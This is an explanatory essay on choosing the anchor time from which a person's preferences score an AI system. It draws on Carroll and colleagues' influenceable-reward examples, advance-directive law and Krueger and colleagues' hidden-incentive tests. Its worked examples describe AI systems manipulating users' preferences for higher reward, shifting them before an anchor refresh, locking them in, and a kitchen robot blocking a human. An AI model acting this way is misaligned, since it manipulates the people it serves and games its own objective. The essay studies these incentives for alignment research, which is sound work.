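# Choosing and refreshing the anchor time when an AI is held to a person's initial preferences

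## What an anchor time is and what can go wrong with it

An anchor time is the moment from which a designer takes a person's preferences to score an AI system's behaviour. The choice matters because people change what they want, and an AI system that deals with the same person for months can contribute to the change. If the score depends on what the person wants at the end, the system can get a higher score by making the person easier to please. One proposal for preventing this is to score the system by the preferences the person had earlier, before it could affect them. This leaves open how early the anchor should be and whether it should ever move.

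*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The assistant refuses if its anchor time is the day of her first request, and places the order if its anchor time is the present.

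Refusing has some merit. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses Odysseus, who binds himself before he hears the Sirens, as a model for systems that refuse a later revision when the person requesting it has predictably fallen under an outside influence. But perhaps Alice has recovered, or has thought it over and decided that she would rather enjoy her food. She may also hold both wishes at once. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, with immediate wants alongside longer commitments, and cite research on people who plan to wait for a reward and then change their minds as the moment of choice approaches. Alice could change her mind in the same way without any influence from a machine.

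Carroll and colleagues then suppose that the assistant learned during training that soothing Alice's worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than nagging her about vegetables does. It soothes her, she eats badly, and she ends up content. Alice would have found this horrifying when she made her first request, but by the end she endorses it. The assistant's conduct helped to bring about the contented Alice, so the designer is no longer choosing between two selves who were going to exist anyway.

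### A model in which preferences can change

A *reward* is a number that scores what happens in one step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward. An *episode* is a bounded stretch of interaction over which the designer adds up the AI's reward. The *planning horizon* is how many steps ahead the AI counts reward when it chooses an action. Episode and horizon can differ in length. For example, a chatbot might hold conversations of fifty turns but choose each reply only for the immediate approval it gets. In the example below, both equal H steps, but they differ when an agent plans past the moment at which its anchor changes.

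The standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process or MDP, has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states, and a single reward function. With only one reward function, the model has no room for a person who comes to judge the same event differently. Carroll and colleagues make room by adding a set Θ of what they call cognitive states. A *dynamic-reward MDP* (DR-MDP) consists of

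- external states s,
- cognitive states θ,
- actions a,
- transition probabilities T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), so that an action can move the person as well as the world,
- a reward function R_θ for every θ.

The cognitive state covers anything in the person that affects how they evaluate events, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences in the strict sense. R_θ is, informally, what a state-of-the-art method for learning rewards would return if someone ran it on the person in state θ. This definition is deliberately practical, but if the method cannot distinguish a hungry Alice from an Alice who has changed her mind, both count as a change of reward function. Carroll and colleagues would rather exclude hunger and mistaken beliefs, but doubt that anyone can do so cleanly. Below, "preferences" is shorthand for everything in the cognitive state.

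Anchoring is possible because R_θ evaluates actions at any time, including times when the person will be in some other state. For example, on the day of her first request, Alice already has a view about what should happen on the day of her second.

Carroll and colleagues find that treating θ as part of the state and keeping a single reward function does not settle which evaluation should count. The modeller has either implicitly chosen to score outcomes by the person's current θ or still has to choose. Once a designer has decided which evaluation counts at each step, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, provided that the state records enough of the history. An anchor schedule is one way of making that decision.

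### The anchor schedule

Write τ(t) for the anchor time that applies to step t (the notation is an addition here and does not come from Carroll and colleagues). The AI's total score over H steps is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_{\tau(t)}}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

We evaluate what happens at time t using the person's state of mind at time τ(t). Each scheme is a different rule for τ. The last column of the table covers steps 0 to 6, with a lag of w = 2, a refresh every K = 3 steps, and episodes that begin at steps 0 and 4.

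| Scheme | Rule | Anchor times for t = 0, 1, …, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | τ(t) = 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Real time | τ(t) = t | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Start of the episode | τ(t) = first step of the episode containing t | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 |
| Lagged window | τ(t) = t − w, or 0 while t < w | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Every K steps | τ(t) = K⌊t/K⌋ | 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 6 |

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. A *refresh* replaces an old anchor with a newer one, which happens wherever the number in the last column goes up. If all episodes have length K, the episode rule and the every-K-steps rule give identical anchor times, but the AI's incentives can differ. The sum of rewards stops at the end of an episode, whereas an agent that keeps collecting reward after a refresh has a stake in what the new anchor will be.

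Carroll and colleagues analyse the deployment rule as "initial reward" and the real-time rule as "real-time reward". They also consider scoring everything by the person's final state, τ(t) = H, which puts the anchor in the future. The notation doesn't cover scoring the AI by what the person would have wanted without the AI, because θ then comes from a history that never happened and has no anchor time on the actual timeline.

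### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Most of what follows uses an example with one external state, two states of mind and two actions. Bob's state of mind is either "natural" or "influenced", and he starts out natural. At each step the AI can either do nothing or influence him by showing him conspiracy theories. The influence lasts one step unless the AI repeats it.

| | AI does nothing | AI influences |
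|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score | −100 | +100 |
| Bob at the next step | natural | influenced |

Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even at times when he would have become a believer, while Influenced Bob always wants to see them, even at times when he would have stopped believing. No policy is best by both sets of numbers, so somebody has to choose which set to use. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normative ambiguity.

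Take the real-time rule first. If the AI does nothing throughout, Bob stays natural and the total is 10H. If it influences him at every step, natural Bob scores the opening move at −100, and from then on influenced Bob is the judge and awards +100 each time:

−100 + 100(H − 1), against 10H.

Over two steps, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, so the AI does best to leave him alone. Over three steps the scores are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. The first step of changing Bob scores 110 points less than doing nothing, but each later step scores 90 more, so two later steps more than make up the loss. Starting late doesn't help, because each step of delay gives up 90 points. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under real-time scoring is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

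(Anyone checking this against the paper should know that its appendix is inconsistent here. One table gives Bob's case as an example of influence that is optimal at every horizon, and another has the AI influencing him at any horizon above one. The main text has it right, and the sums confirm it.)

The result does not depend heavily on the particular numbers. Suppose natural Bob hated conspiracy theories ten times as much and scored the first exposure at −1,000. By the same arithmetic (the paper does not include this variant), influence would give a higher total reward from thirteen steps instead of three. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for settings with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the long-run average reward available after the change exceeds the best average available without it, then for some sufficiently long horizon every optimal policy under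 real-time scoring brings the change about. Bob's influence wears off, so the theorem does not strictly cover him, but the mechanism is the same: a permanent gain outweighs a one-time loss when the AI plans far enough ahead.

A defender of real-time scoring can accept that, if the numbers are right, Bob gets more out of life as a believer and the AI should make him one. Carroll and colleagues answer that the sum treats points from natural Bob and influenced Bob as comparable, which philosophers and economists have long disputed, and that no learning method is good enough to be trusted to convert between them. If natural Bob's −100 were made to grow in size with the number of steps he stands to lose, influenced Bob would be entitled to raise his own numbers in response, and the two could keep raising them without end. Every schedule that refreshes the anchor has the same comparability problem,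 because it adds up points from more than one version of the person. Only a permanent anchor avoids it, by using one version's scores throughout.

Real-time scoring is also close to what some deployed systems do. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) typically treats clicks or other engagement as its reward. Each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment, which earlier recommendations may have changed.

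This is why an earlier anchor is appealing. With τ(t) = 0, every influence action in Bob's case scores 110 points less than doing nothing, whether the AI takes it at step 0 or step 500. His later enthusiasm is never counted, however long the horizon. A later anchor makes the problem worse. If Bob's final state determines the score, influencing him scores higher than doing nothing even when H = 1, because the AI's only action also determines the preferences used to score it. An early anchor can also fail, for example when Bob was already influenced on the day of deployment.

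Carroll and colleagues show the limits of any schedule by telling a second story with the same four numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her there. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at +10; when energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and inaction at −100. Many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone will want it to nudge Diana. But the AI leaves both alone under the deployment anchor and influences both under real-time scoring over three or more steps. A rule based only on time cannot distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that the problem arises partly because the model leaves out information, and they doubt that anyone could elicit all of it in practice.

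### Influence, staleness and shifting before a refresh

To tell whether the AI changed Bob, we need to know his *natural drift*, which is how his preferences would change if the AI took no action. Formally, natural drift is the probability distribution over whole sequences θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} that results when the AI does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution, and a scoring rule creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy influences the person. If the AI does nothing, Bob remains natural. Under real-time scoring with H ≥ 3, the optimal policy has him influenced from step 1 onward, so there is an influence incentive, but there is none with H = 2.

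Under this definition, an influence incentive exists only if every optimal policy moves the person's preferences off their natural course. If even one leaves them on that course, there is no incentive under the definition, although a system might still settle on another optimal policy that moves them off it. The definition also doesn't depend on intent. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI rewarded purely for acting at random would have an influence incentive if its random behaviour happened to shift people's preferences. An influence incentive isn't necessarily bad, since a good tutor has one too.

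The weak spot is the baseline, because a recommender has to show something and so has no obvious form of inaction. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran also measure influence against a baseline policy, but they let it vary with the setting. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor. By that standard, an AI tutor that changes its pupils as much as a human tutor would, and in the same direction, has not deviated from the baseline.

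The first problem with an early anchor is *staleness*, the gap between the anchored preferences and those the person now holds for reasons the AI did not improperly cause. Staleness covers more than natural drift. If the assistant gives Alice accurate information about nutrition and she revises her diet, her old request is stale even though the AI contributed to the change. The definition depends heavily on what counts as improper influence, which the model does not compute.

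*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) has some evidence on how fast anchors go stale, from a survey in which no AI system was trying to influence anyone. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which of the two should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, over three to five sessions spanning up to two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed 6–20% of the time on average, and they changed more often on pairs that involved more trade-offs.

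That figure pools changes between sessions with changes inside a single session, and some of those changes must come from fatigue or inattention, so it is not a rate of drift. Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of drift by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the more their models differed. For participants who were unstable by both measures, the error of models trained to predict their choices also rose over time. So for some people an anchor can lose accuracy within a fortnight. The same data also give a reason not to refresh too eagerly, because an answer someone gives when tired may be a worse guide than the one it replaces.

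A stale anchor does damage even if the AI never influences the person's preferences. For example, the AI keeps declining to order Alice a burger even though she wants one. In *lock-in*, the AI also keeps the person at the anchored preferences, or pushes them back, when they would otherwise have changed. Carroll and colleagues adapted the term from debates about advanced AI freezing the values of whole societies, but here it applies to one person using one system. Suppose the anchor dates from a moment when Bob was influenced, and he would return to his natural state one step later if left alone. The AI's best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. Asking him again may not help, because influenced Bob will ask for more of them.

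Refreshing the anchor addresses staleness but allows the other main failure, *pre-refresh shifting*, which means changing a person's preferences before a refresh so that the new anchor is easier to satisfy. If the current anchor is natural Bob and the next refresh is one step away, an influence action now scores −100. The refresh then takes its new anchor from the influenced Bob, and each further influence action scores +100 until the following refresh. In the model, the stored anchor becomes part of the state, and the AI's actions can change it.

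Real-time scoring is the extreme case, with the anchor refreshed at every step. In Bob's story, the AI took the −100 at the start in exchange for being judged more favorably at step 1. Spacing the refreshes out gives the AI fewer chances to make that trade, but each new anchor then lasts longer, so the AI gains more from successfully shifting the person's preferences. Whether the shift benefits the AI overall depends on the interval between refreshes and on how far ahead the AI counts its future scores.

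## Preferences fixed at deployment

The simplest anchor schedule has no refresh. The designer learns what the person wants at time 0 and scores everything the AI does afterwards by those preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial-reward objective. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value of

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

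The AI is held to the person's preferences at deployment, θ₀, however long it runs. One common way of building AI systems may have the same effect. A developer first fits a reward model, a program that predicts how a person would rate an outcome, and then trains the AI by reinforcement learning to earn high predicted ratings. If nobody updates the reward model during the second stage, the AI is trained to satisfy the preferences the person had during the first. Carroll and colleagues offer this as one interpretation. The standard way of training chatbots on human comparisons seems to them more like final-reward scoring, because raters judge a response after seeing it.

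### What a permanent anchor prevents

Suppose Bob starts out natural and the AI influences him at k of the H steps. Natural Bob judges every step, so the total is

$$10(H-k) - 100k = 10H - 110k$$

The AI never earns back the 110 points that each influence action costs, so the best k is zero, and it would still be zero if influenced Bob loved conspiracy theories a thousand times as much. (The formula is an addition here, but it agrees with the optimal policy that Carroll and colleagues give.)

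A test from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues generalizes this point. It checks whether an agent could change its score if it could also set some variable directly. Suppose the AI had a dial for Bob's state of mind, separate from its choice of what to show him. It could turn Bob into a believer without losing any score and, under real-time scoring, collect +100 at every step. Turning the dial would not affect its score under the deployment anchor.

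Time 0 also comes before the AI has done anything, so this AI did not talk Bob into whatever he wants on that day. Anyone who proposes a later anchor has to argue separately that the AI behaved well until then.

Some people also want the anchor to stay fixed. Alice expected to change her mind about food and wanted help resisting that change. An assistant that always followed her latest wish could not give her that help.

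### When Bob starts out influenced

Suppose Bob is already influenced on deployment day, perhaps because he has spent a year with another recommender. His influenced preferences then permanently determine the AI's score, and each step of inaction earns 200 points less than a step of influence. Over ten steps, constant influence scores 1,000 and constant inaction scores −1,000.

Yet inaction would return Bob to his natural state, and he would then rate each of the remaining nine steps of inaction at +10. None of those points count toward the AI's reward, because natural Bob is no longer the judge. Carroll and colleagues also consider a case where Bob has a small chance of recovering on his own while the AI is still showing him conspiracy theories. If he does, the optimal policy immediately influences him back. Natural Bob rates that exposure at −100, but the AI records +100 for it.

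For any horizon of two steps or more, this is an influence incentive as defined earlier. Bob's natural drift would have made him natural from step 1, and every optimal policy prevents that. The same scoring rule therefore gives the AI no reason to influence Bob if he starts out natural, but a strong reason if he starts out influenced. In the second case, the fact that this AI did not shape the anchor does little to protect him.

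Carroll and colleagues give a more realistic version with a therapy chatbot. A developer learns a reward model from the current preferences of a user, Charlie, and trains the chatbot on simulated conversations to score well on that model over many turns. Charlie currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, so the trained chatbot will probably encourage them, even if Charlie would have questioned them later. People often start therapy when their judgement of what helps them is at its worst, so a therapy chatbot is likely to have this problem with many users.

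A designer could inspect θ₀ before fixing it, and refuse to anchor on someone in a bad state. This is sensible, but it gives up a good part of the original argument. If the designer picks preferences because they are good, it no longer matters much that they came first. Carroll and colleagues treat this as a separate objective, which they call privileged reward, and point out that somebody has to make a moral judgement to choose the privileged preferences.

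### Fulfilling a wish that changes the person

Bob's lock-in keeps him where he began, but a permanent anchor can also move a person away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man called Derek, whose one great ambition is to be a poet, even though poetry would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he lived as a poet, he would hate it.

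Under the deployment anchor, the AI is judged by the preferences of the ambitious Derek of day 0, who wants it to make him a poet and keep him one. The optimal policy does so. Derek then comes to dislike being a poet, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it is still judged by his day 0 preferences. In his new state he scores his life at −10 a step, so after a hundred steps as a poet his own scores total −1,000 (this report's calculation), while the AI does perfectly by its own measure. Under real-time scoring, which did so badly with natural Bob, the AI leaves Derek alone.

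Changing the −10 to −10,000 would not change the optimal policy, because the later Derek's scores never enter the objective. This is what Carroll and colleagues mean when they say that initial-reward scoring can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of real-time reward.

Carroll and colleagues call the policy undesirable but concede that this is a moral judgment to which a reader may object. Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway, and many people would defend an assistant that helped him try. The first push seems easier to defend than the thousandth. By the thousandth, Derek has tried the life he wanted and learned something about it that he did not know on day 0, but a permanent anchor gives him no way to use that knowledge.

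In Derek's case, the AI aims to get him to write poetry, and his changed preferences and unhappiness are by-products. In another example, the AI has to change a man's preferences to get a better outcome by his original ones. The man drinks one unit of water a day, would like to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him more anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three, so that he drinks two. His original self scores two units at 0 and one unit at −1, so the AI makes him anxious, even though his anxious self scores two units at −5. Carroll and colleagues call the example slightly implausible and find it hard to say whether the AI has done wrong.

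### Keeping a cook away from the onions

The person in these examples mostly judges, but real users also act, and their actions depend on what they want. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the video game *Overcooked* in which a human and a robot cook soup together. The human can put onions into pots, or fetch a plate and carry a finished soup to the counter. Each soup takes three onions and one plate and earns 25 points.

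The human also has a preference between the two jobs, represented by a number θ between 0 and 1. The reward at each step is the change in game score, plus θ if the human delivers an onion, plus 1 − θ if the human delivers a plate. The human grows to like the job they do, so delivering an onion moves θ halfway towards 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway towards 0.

Suppose the human starts with θ = 0, so they enjoy only plates. They wander into a far corner of the kitchen, find nothing interesting, and on the way back notice that they could drop an onion into a pot with almost no extra effort. Doing so would help the score, but it would also raise θ from 0 to ½. The onion job would then be worth 3 × ½ = 1.5 points of enjoyment per soup and the plate job only ½ (by this report's own calculation, which ignores further changes in θ), so the human would want to work on onions. The anchored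 objective would still count plates and give nothing for onions, so the robot has a reason to block the human before they pick up the onion or put it in the pot.

In this kitchen example, the robot would benefit from being able to set the human's preferences even under the deployment anchor, because those preferences determine which job the human does, and the robot's score depends on the job. Scoring the AI by the person's initial preferences stops it from gaining by changing the standard it is scored against, but it can still gain by controlling what the person chooses to do next.

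The stakes are small in this version, because the anchored human gets at most one point of enjoyment per soup from carrying the plate, against 25 for the soup. If the robot's blocking loses the team one soup, it has to protect the plate bonus on about 25 others to make up for it. Carroll and colleagues describe what the robot would have reason to do, but did not train one to see whether it does. The example also counts against real-time scoring. A soup takes three onions and only one plate, so under that rule the robot gains by blocking the plates until the human gives up and learns to like onions. Only the deployment anchor gives the robot reason to prevent a change that the human was about to make without any help.

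### Which day is deployment?

Carroll and colleagues' model has one person and one time 0, so "deployment" is unambiguous. A product has many users who arrive at different times, so a designer who promises to use "initial preferences" could mean at least three things.

| Anchor at | Whose preferences count | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | the people who gave the training feedback | most users |
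| Product release | the people whom the company consulted at launch | everyone who joins later |
| First session | each user, on a different date | anything the user learns from using the product |

If a developer collects feedback a year before releasing a model, and someone starts using the model three years after release, the training anchor is four years old on that user's first day and the release anchor is three years old. Both reflect other people's preferences, so only the first-session anchor is based on the user's own.

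With the first two, the anchor can become outdated even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 100 users at release, of whom 70 want it to be strict about medical advice and 30 want it to be relaxed. Another 100 people join during the next year, of whom 20 want it strict and 80 want it relaxed. If all the original users keep their views, the majority is now 110 to 90 for relaxed. If the company had fixed the majority view at release, the chatbot would stay strict.

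The first-session anchor avoids this, but people know least about a product on the day they first open it, and may have no view on most of what it will end up doing for them. They may also arrive like influenced Bob, after years with a predecessor or a competitor. The argument that the anchor predates the AI's influence depends on counting each system separately. If a company replaces its model every few months and keeps the same users, the old model may already have shaped their preferences by their first session with the new one. And if each new version counts as a new deployment, the anchor is refreshed with every release instead of staying fixed.

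### How much authority an earlier self has

Doctors and courts have long faced a similar problem with advance directives, the instructions people leave for a time when they can no longer make medical decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the orthodox legal view, which is to honour such instructions where they exist. That view took shape around cases like persistent vegetative state, in which the patient has no present interests that could conflict with the earlier ones. Dementia is a harder case: a woman who prizes her intellect may ask, while she is well, that nobody prolong her life if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Years later she has the disease, enjoys gardening and music, and no longer has that wish.

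The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin sided with the earlier self of a contented patient called Margo. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* recounts two of his arguments. The first is that respecting Margo's autonomy includes respecting the choices she made when she was capable of making them, which he called precedent autonomy. The second concerns her welfare. He argued that it would be cruel to put her through a period of life that conflicts with what she most cared about, even if she has forgotten caring about it. The second argument relies on a distinction between critical interests, whose neglect makes a life worse, and experiential interests, which matter for the enjoyment they bring. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, gives a casual player's round of golf as an example of an experiential interest.

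The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed and would set aside the earlier wishes when a patient with incurable dementia has an enjoyable life. In *Advance Care Planning*, she lists three reasons for limiting dementia directives: people face barriers to an informed choice when they sign, they are poor at predicting what life with dementia will be like, and the directives could harm people living with the condition. She also raises the possibility that a directive discriminates against the later self.

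Dworkin's side of the dispute offers much less support for a permanent anchor than it first appears to. He gave the earlier self authority only after a drastic loss, when the person can no longer act from conviction or a sense of self. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, losing the ability to make complicated medical decisions is usually not enough. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska objected even to that threshold. She argued that a patient who still values something, such as her family, keeps her authority even if she is too confused to act on it, and that her carers should help her to do so. Alice, with her order for fast food, is above every threshold proposed in this debate, and a hospital would follow her present decision over her old one. The deployment anchor gives her earlier self a power that Dworkin granted only when a person had lost her autonomy.

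A defender of the anchor can answer that an AI under real-time scoring can raise its score by changing Alice's mind, while no such incentive lies behind the changes dementia makes to Margo's. A later preference would then be discounted because of where it came from, regardless of the person's mental capacity. That is a reasonable position, but it supports discounting only the preferences that the AI improperly caused, and the deployment anchor discounts all later preferences. Dresser's doubts about prediction also apply directly, because on day 0 the user is asked about a life with the product that they have not yet lived.

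Mental health law offers a closer model for people who want to bind themselves. Under a *Ulysses contract*, someone arranges in advance for others to override a refusal they expect to make later. The Nebraska Legislature's *Advance Mental Health Care Directives Act* rests on a finding that mental illness can be episodic and include periods when a person cannot give informed consent. Laidalw (2021), in *Mental Health Advance Directives in Estate Planning Engagements*, describes the Act's binding clauses as Ulysses provisions. The form in the Nebraska Legislature's *2022 Nebraska Revised Statutes* (2022) lets signers tick a box to make the directive irrevocable while they are incapable of consenting, then choose what it covers, such as particular drugs or admission to a treatment facility for up to 21 days. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska § 30-4407* (2026), someone who does not tick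 the box can revoke the directive even while incapacitated.

Alice's request resembles this in that she asked to be bound, and only on one subject. But the initial-reward objective also binds Bob, Charlie and Derek, who didn't ask to be bound, and it binds them on every subject, even while they are well, for as long as the AI runs. That some people want to bind themselves is a good reason to offer the option, but a poor reason to impose it on everyone.

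Some legislatures also limit how long a psychiatric directive lasts. *Advance directive for psychiatric issues*, an undated trade article, counts ten US states where they expire after two to five years. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Individuals who may make an advance directive for behavioral health treatment* (2001), only an adult who is not incapable may make a directive, and it lasts for five years unless the person revokes it sooner. If the person is incapable when the five years end, the directive stays in force until they are no longer incapable, provided that their doctor or other provider already has it and the required finding of incapacity has been made.

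The exception matters for anchoring because it keeps the old instructions in force when the person is in the condition they wrote them for. Applied to Bob, a rule of this sort would let natural Bob's preferences expire only on a day when he is natural. An AI that influenced him just before the expiry date would gain nothing, because the old anchor would continue. The rule also requires people to be capable when they sign, so influenced Bob could not have set the first anchor either. These protections depend on someone other than the AI deciding who is capable, and here the analogy weakens, because the law normally treats a man who has come to believe in conspiracy theories as a competent adult. Influenced Bob would therefore pass the Louisiana test both when he signs and when the directive expires. Expiry also leaves a person unprotected when they next fall ill if they haven't noticed that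 their directive has lapsed. Asking people to renew would help with that, but it would give the AI a date to prepare for.

### Leaving room for legitimate change

Carroll and colleagues do not say which changes of preference deserve respect, and refer to Nora Ammann's work on AI and the malleability of human values. On her account, a change in someone's values is legitimate to the extent that they remain able to notice what is happening to them, question it and steer it. A friend can recommend a novel without damaging this ability. Influence that does damage it, such as a system wearing a person down until they agree, makes the change illegitimate.

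Ammann argues that preventing legitimate change is a harm in itself. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change them would be authoritarian, even if everyone in it got what they currently wanted. She also borrows one of John Stuart Mill's arguments for free speech. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should act on their best present understanding and protect their ability to revise it.

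Ammann's account of how metrics gradually narrow what people notice applies closely to a reward function fixed on day 0. Building on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, she observes that once people write a value down as a metric, they look for what it measures and stop noticing the rest. For example, a school that adopts grade averages pays less attention to curiosity. People normally catch such mistakes because something outside the metric strikes them as important, but an AI that optimises hard for the metric gives them fewer chances to do so. Ammann's example is George, who asks his assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it picks whatever best fits his existing values, he is less likely to come across something he would have learned to value.

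George is worse off than he needs to be because of what he never encounters, even though nobody is pushing him back to an earlier state. His assistant may have no influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense, because without the assistant he might have taken up no hobby at all. Ammann argues only that this kind of loss tends to happen, and she does not measure how strong the tendency is. Explicit values have uses, and a designer might find ways to state them while keeping people alert to what they leave out.

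A designer might be able to keep the permanent anchor and still allow for change, because most people have views about how they would like their own preferences to develop. Alice might say on day 0 that the assistant should follow her later decisions about food if she has thought them over, but ignore them if she is hungry and it is midnight. The initial-reward objective cannot take account of this as it stands, because Alice's original reward function evaluates the state of the world, the action and the next state, and has no input for what she wants at the time. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another. Some of the lock-in in their examples would then go away, because the original reward function of a person who welcomed revision could reflect that.

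If the designer asks Influenced Bob on deployment day how his preferences should develop, he will ask for them to stay as they are.

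## A new anchor for each episode

A compromise between a permanent anchor and one that moves at every step is to read the person's preferences at the start of each session or task and score that episode by them until it ends. Each episode has its own sum, and the AI chooses actions to raise only the current episode's sum.

Two objectives that Carroll and colleagues analyse are the extreme cases of this scheme. If one episode lasts for the whole deployment, the scheme is the same as the initial-reward objective. If every episode lasts one step, it becomes what they call myopic reward, where the AI does whatever the person's present self rates highest and ignores everything afterwards. A chat, a tutoring lesson or a shopping trip falls in between.

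The anchor can never be older than the current episode, which limits how stale it can get. The drawback is that Alice's request for help with her diet lapses when that conversation ends. If she opens a new one at midnight to order a burger, the new anchor reflects her preferences at that moment, when she wants the burger. To bind herself for longer, she would need a standing instruction that the assistant keeps separately from the anchor.

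### Why the AI gains nothing by preparing Bob for the next session

Suppose Bob's sessions last ten steps and follow one another without a break, and he starts out natural. The cheapest way to have him begin the second session as a believer is to show him a conspiracy theory on the last step of the first. (The sums in this table and the later ones about Bob extend the published example.)

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Both |
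|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Bob alone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Influence him on the last step of session 1 and throughout session 2 | −10 | 1,000 | 990 |

An AI that counted both sessions would influence Bob. One that counts only the first compares 100 with −10 and leaves him alone, because its sum includes the loss of 110 but not the gain of 900 in the next session. With sessions of K steps, that gain is 90K, which exceeds the loss whenever K is at least 2. For sessions that long, the AI leaves Bob alone only because its sum ends before the next session.

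This protects Bob only if he starts the session in his natural state. If he starts it influenced, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories through the last step, as it would under the deployment anchor, so he starts the next session influenced too. He stays a believer for as long as the sessions continue, even though no session's score depends on the next one. A break between sessions would let him return to his natural state before the next anchor is set, but many real changes of mind would last overnight.

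### When training rewards what happens after the session

The result for natural Bob requires that nothing in training rewards the AI for its effects on later episodes. Writing the reward as a sum over one session does not guarantee this. For example, a company might train an assistant on single conversations but choose between versions by how many users return the following month. That choice favours any version whose conversations happen to make users easier to please later.

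Carroll and colleagues prove a related result about recommender systems. Suppose a recommender picks each video by its predicted effect on the session's total watch time, as YouTube's did in 2016. It chooses one video at a time, without planning ahead. Its developers repeatedly deploy it, record what users go on to watch, and retrain the predictor on those records. Each round improves on the last, and if the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found.

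Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a system is best thought of as the longest horizon in the metrics it optimises. The episode scheme still works if the metric is watch time within a session, because the horizon ends with the session, but if the metric is whether the user still subscribes a year later, the horizon is a year. The proof requires good predictions and a stable environment, and real recommenders also filter and re-rank their choices, so they leave open how strong the effect is in practice.

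### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when a learner that should ignore the future begins to exploit it. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Such shifts can also be good, as when a collision warning changes the data it receives by making collisions rarer.

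Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would come to show that behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. Episode boundaries hide an incentive without removing it. Shifting Bob still raises the total over two sessions from 200 to 990, but training on single sessions gives the AI no signal of this. Krueger and colleagues asked whether changing the training method could reveal such an incentive while the performance measure stayed the same.

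They built two "unit tests", environments simple enough that a learner could be expected to pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A learner fails to the extent that it accepts a worse guess now to get an easier task later.

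The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | +½ | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point immediately and loses a full point at the next step. The learner gives no weight to future reward, so it should defect, and it passes if it does. Cooperating counts as failure because the learner gives up reward now to improve its later circumstances. An AI that gave up 110 points to start Bob's next session with a believer would be doing the same.

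Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many learners train in parallel while an outer loop adjusts them. After every interval of T steps, the outer loop replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best-scoring 20%, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The loop ranked the learners only by their performance on the last step of the interval, using the same measure as before. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests. Failures became more common as the population grew from 10 to 1,000 and as the intervals got shorter.

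One explanation is that the outer loop optimizes over a longer horizon than the learners do. A learner that cooperates just before the last step of an interval starts that step in a better position, so it scores higher and gets copied. But this requires an interval of at least two steps, and learners also failed with one-step intervals (T = 1). Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation between a learner's successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago too, so cooperators tend to score higher even though cooperating lowers the score for the current step.

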